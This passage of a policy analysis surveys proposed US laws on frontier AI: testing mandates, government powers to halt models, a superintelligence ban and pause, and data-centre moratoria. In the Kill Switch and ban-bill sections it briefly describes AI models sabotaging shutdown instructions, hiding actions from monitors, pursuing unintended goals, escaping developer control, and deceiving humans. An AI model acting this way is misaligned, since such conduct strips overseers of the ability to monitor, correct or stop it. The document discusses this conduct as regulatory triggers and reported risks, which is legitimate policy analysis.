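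| Pause above a computing threshold, and a ban on superintelligence | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Progressive Democrats, Bernie Sanders, some AI company employees | Sent to committee | Chairs of House Oversight and Senate Commerce |
| Halt to building data centres | Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Introduced in the Senate; voters passed local restrictions | A Senate committee chair |

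Democrats will take over these chairs in January 2027, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

### From licensing to compulsory testing

The 2023 framework would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated models or models for high-risk uses, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The body would have run a licensing system with audits. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). In September 2025, he and Hawley introduced their bill on testing frontier models.

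That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would impose weaker requirements than a licensing law. It covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anyone who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

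A developer would comply by taking part in the tests and supplying what officials asked for, so a model could apparently do badly and still go on sale. The Energy Department would also draw up a plan for permanent oversight, which might later lead to a licence. The bill is easier to defend than the 2023 framework because senators can vote to find out how dangerous the models are without deciding in advance what to forbid.

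President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring developers to get a licence before they release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A later president could revoke the order, but Trump is unlikely to sign a bill that contradicts it.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department act only after certain events. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists several, including a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Officials could also intervene if a model's unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or did $100 million in damage. They would have to match their orders to the danger, for example by having the company disable one capability before shutting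 down the whole model. The company would carry out the order itself, so officials would not need direct access to its servers.

Anthropic's draft bill has a much higher threshold. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused widespread deaths or that much damage. The government could act before any harm occurred, but it would have to persuade a judge that the harm was close.

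Companies can accept a government power to halt models more easily than a licence because it affects them little until an emergency and doesn't require an agency to approve every release. Four safety groups, including ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI, backed the Kill Switch Act, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Lau and colleagues report that after the election, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also called for government authority to halt catastrophically risky models.

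Governments already have some of this power, through the EU's AI Act and the export controls that the Commerce Department used on Anthropic's models. Congress would therefore partly be deciding who may use it, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. Settling those questions might appeal to companies that dislike the present uncertainty, but it gives Trump little reason to sign, since a statute like the one Anthropic proposed would involve a judge in decisions his officials can now make themselves.

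### A pause with no fixed end

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version the next day. The bill combines a temporary pause, a licensing system and a permanent ban. When Sanders announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

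During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10²⁵ operations or release one that was not already on the market, according to The Standard. This rule is the closest the main federal bills come to a cap on computing power. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law and the same as the EU's, where developers that cross it take on extra duties but can continue training.

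The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The strictest licensing proposal now in Congress is therefore part of the ban bill. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes it as a permit system that would give the department complete access to developers' data centres.

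A pause without a fixed end is harder to win support for than the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter requested. A president who disliked the new department could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty, and Congress could do so by underfunding it, so opponents can reasonably call the pause an indefinite ban. The sponsors could respond by giving the department a deadline and writing temporary rules that would take effect if it missed the deadline.

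The scope of the permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which changed within three weeks. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, the definition covered only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The earlier wording could have outlawed a model that was only as good as people at many kinds of work.

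The bill would also prohibit "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Researchers have already reported deception by existing models, so this clause could affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence, depending on how the department measured deception. Reckless violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to operate.

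Some people who might otherwise work on such systems support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the Kill Switch Act, did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". If a group that campaigns on this danger hesitates, sponsors will find it hard to win over four Republican senators. Wilkins was unsure whether even moderate Democrats would back the bill.

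### Slowing together and slowing by law

In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began saying publicly that development was going too fast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on 12 September urging a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN. Employees of AI companies also signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

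Agreeing to slow down together is different from supporting a law that requires it. ANI reported that Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would match that. Earlier in the year, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Hassabis had said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei had favoured trying to slow down if other countries did.

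An executive can sincerely support slowing down and still lobby against the bill. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals. A law would remove that problem among American companies but would not bind Chinese ones, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

Voluntary coordination may also need Congress's help. Antitrust law generally forbids agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce, and a pact to delay new models could look like one. Congress could pass a narrow exemption for safety pauses that wouldn't require any company to stop. This would be much easier to pass than a mandatory pause, but any company could still leave the pact if a rival got ahead.

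Trump rejected even a coordinated slowdown. On 14 September he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. At the United Nations the following week, he said, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). He also wanted officials to use "super intelligence" as a flattering new name for AI in general, so he may not have been defending the systems that Sanders wants to ban, but his opposition to regulation was clear.

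### Why data centres are easier to stop

Restrictions on data centres are the nearest thing to an AI moratorium that American voters have approved. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that communities voted on about 45 data-centre measures in November 2026 and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Some of the others may not have been restrictive, so these numbers don't give a success rate for restrictive measures. The main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

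In James Q. Wilson's terms, the benefits of a frontier safety law are spread thinly, whereas blocking a data centre directly benefits its neighbours, who would otherwise live with the noise and possibly higher electricity bills. They have a strong reason to attend a planning meeting, and the officials they need to persuade live nearby. Communities can also use existing planning powers. The company can often build elsewhere, so it may have less reason to fight a local refusal than a national ban.

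For the same reason, these measures do little to restrict models. A pause on approvals, such as the one in Texas, can delay new sites, but it doesn't stop a developer from training a model in an existing data centre or in another state. If enough places refused new sites, the shortage would slow developers, but it would also affect hospitals and banks that rent computing power. Support for these measures may also fade if companies deal with the local costs. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that the White House has asked data-centre operators, utilities and governors to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" to limit data centres' effect on household electricity costs.

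Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have tried to use this local anger to win national rules. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced on 25 March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws protecting the public from AI. Those laws would have to include government approval of AI systems before release, limits on electricity prices and protection against job losses, according to Gizmodo. The bill gives people who dislike data centres a reason to support licensing. But it also ties their complaint to several disputes that are much harder for Congress to settle, and a senator who wants cheaper electricity could support a separate bill on electricity prices.

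### What a simulation can add

With so few votes to study, some researchers have turned to simulation. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict what happens to AI policies, using 1,233 bills, laws and other measures. For each measure, language models play the parties it affects, such as chipmakers, foreign governments and regulators, based on each party's past votes, lobbying records and company filings. The models predict whether the measure will pass, whom it will affect and whether it will help or harm them.

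As safeguards, Le and colleagues train on measures from before 2024, test on later ones, and score predictions against human-labelled records or official outcomes. They warn, however, that keeping later events out of the prompt can't remove what a language model learned about those events in its original training. A single model trained on the records predicted effects on the parties best, and splitting the work among separate agents did not improve on it.

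A simulation is much less informative about whether a frontier licence would pass after a catastrophic AI attack. Congress has never voted on such a licence, and no such attack has happened, so there is nothing to check the result against. The simulation might well show the licence failing in normal times and passing easily after an attack, but that result would mostly reflect its assumptions about how strongly senators fear voters, how hard companies would resist and whether the president would change his mind.

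Someone could still use the simulator to find out which assumption matters most. For example, a licensing law might pass in the simulator after an attack only if the president stopped opposing it, however frightened the public was. Campaigners could then compare that hypothesis with real cases, such as the failure of the background-check bill after Sandy Hook.

### Cost, China and enforcement

In *Rules for Robots*, the economist James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a general case against strict AI laws. He compares AI licences with occupational licences, which keep out competitors and raise prices, and expects small firms and open-source developers to suffer most. He wants governments to consider lighter tools first, such as requiring companies to disclose information or register.

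The objection is weaker against a rule with a high threshold. The Kill Switch Act would cover only companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model, and it exempts academic and non-commercial use. The objection applies more strongly to the pause in the ban bill, because that pause applies above a computing threshold. The pause would also delay some benefits. When Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause after the election, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life. Casar answers such concerns by saying that the bill would not stop all AI and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. But researchers could not train new systems above the threshold during the pause.

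Broughel also compares fear of superintelligence with the debate over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Using a framework by Fred Smith, his institute's founder, he argues that governments should first ask whether the danger is real, then how large it is, and then what politics can do about it. He warns that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly for extinction risks, because even a small chance of saving humanity can seem to justify almost any sacrifice.

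The comparison can also support the other side. Broughel accepts that scientists now tend to agree that the planet is warming, so the uncertainty of the 1990s was a poor reason to be confident that waiting would be harmless. He apparently wrote in 2023, before AI agents had broken into a real company. His warning about extreme risks is still fair, since the same reasoning could justify any restriction, including one that does not reduce the danger.

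The Kyoto Protocol is a better guide to the politics. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and an AI pause that left out China would face the same objection as Kyoto.

Sanders and Casar would direct the government to seek an international ban and use export controls against countries that refuse. Representative Ro Khanna wanted an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Congress could instead pass a pause that takes effect only when the president certifies that China has accepted equivalent limits. That would meet the conditions Hassabis and Amodei set, and it would probably win more votes. But it would do nothing until there was a treaty, and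 a president who opposed the pause could decline to negotiate one.

Enforcement would be easiest at large data centres, which need huge amounts of electricity and specialised chips. But the computing threshold could soon be out of date. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below the bill's threshold. The bill would therefore have the new department's head adjust the threshold every year, but a head who wanted faster development could presumably raise it.

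### Events that would raise the odds

Campaigners and forecasters can watch for several changes, which would help different measures:

- **A committee vote on a power to halt models, with Republican support.** This could happen in 2027. It would show that the chairs had stopped being the main obstacle.
- **A second frontier developer endorsing the text of a halt-power bill.** Company statements in favour of "regulation" or a slower pace are weaker evidence.
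- **An agreement with China that includes inspections.** This would help a pause most, because it would weaken the main argument against one.
- **A Republican sponsor for a pause or a ban.** Support from one senator would not pass the bill, but it would make the path to 60 votes more believable.
- **A reliable government test for dangerous capabilities.** A licence needs a standard that a model can pass or fail, and the Energy Department programme could help to produce one.
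- **Serious harm to people outside the AI industry.** This would help most if a bill already covered the kind of failure that caused it.
- **A change in the president's position, or a new president.** Possible Democratic candidates for 2028 were already publishing AI plans in September 2026, but even a winner who wanted a licence would not take office until January 2029.
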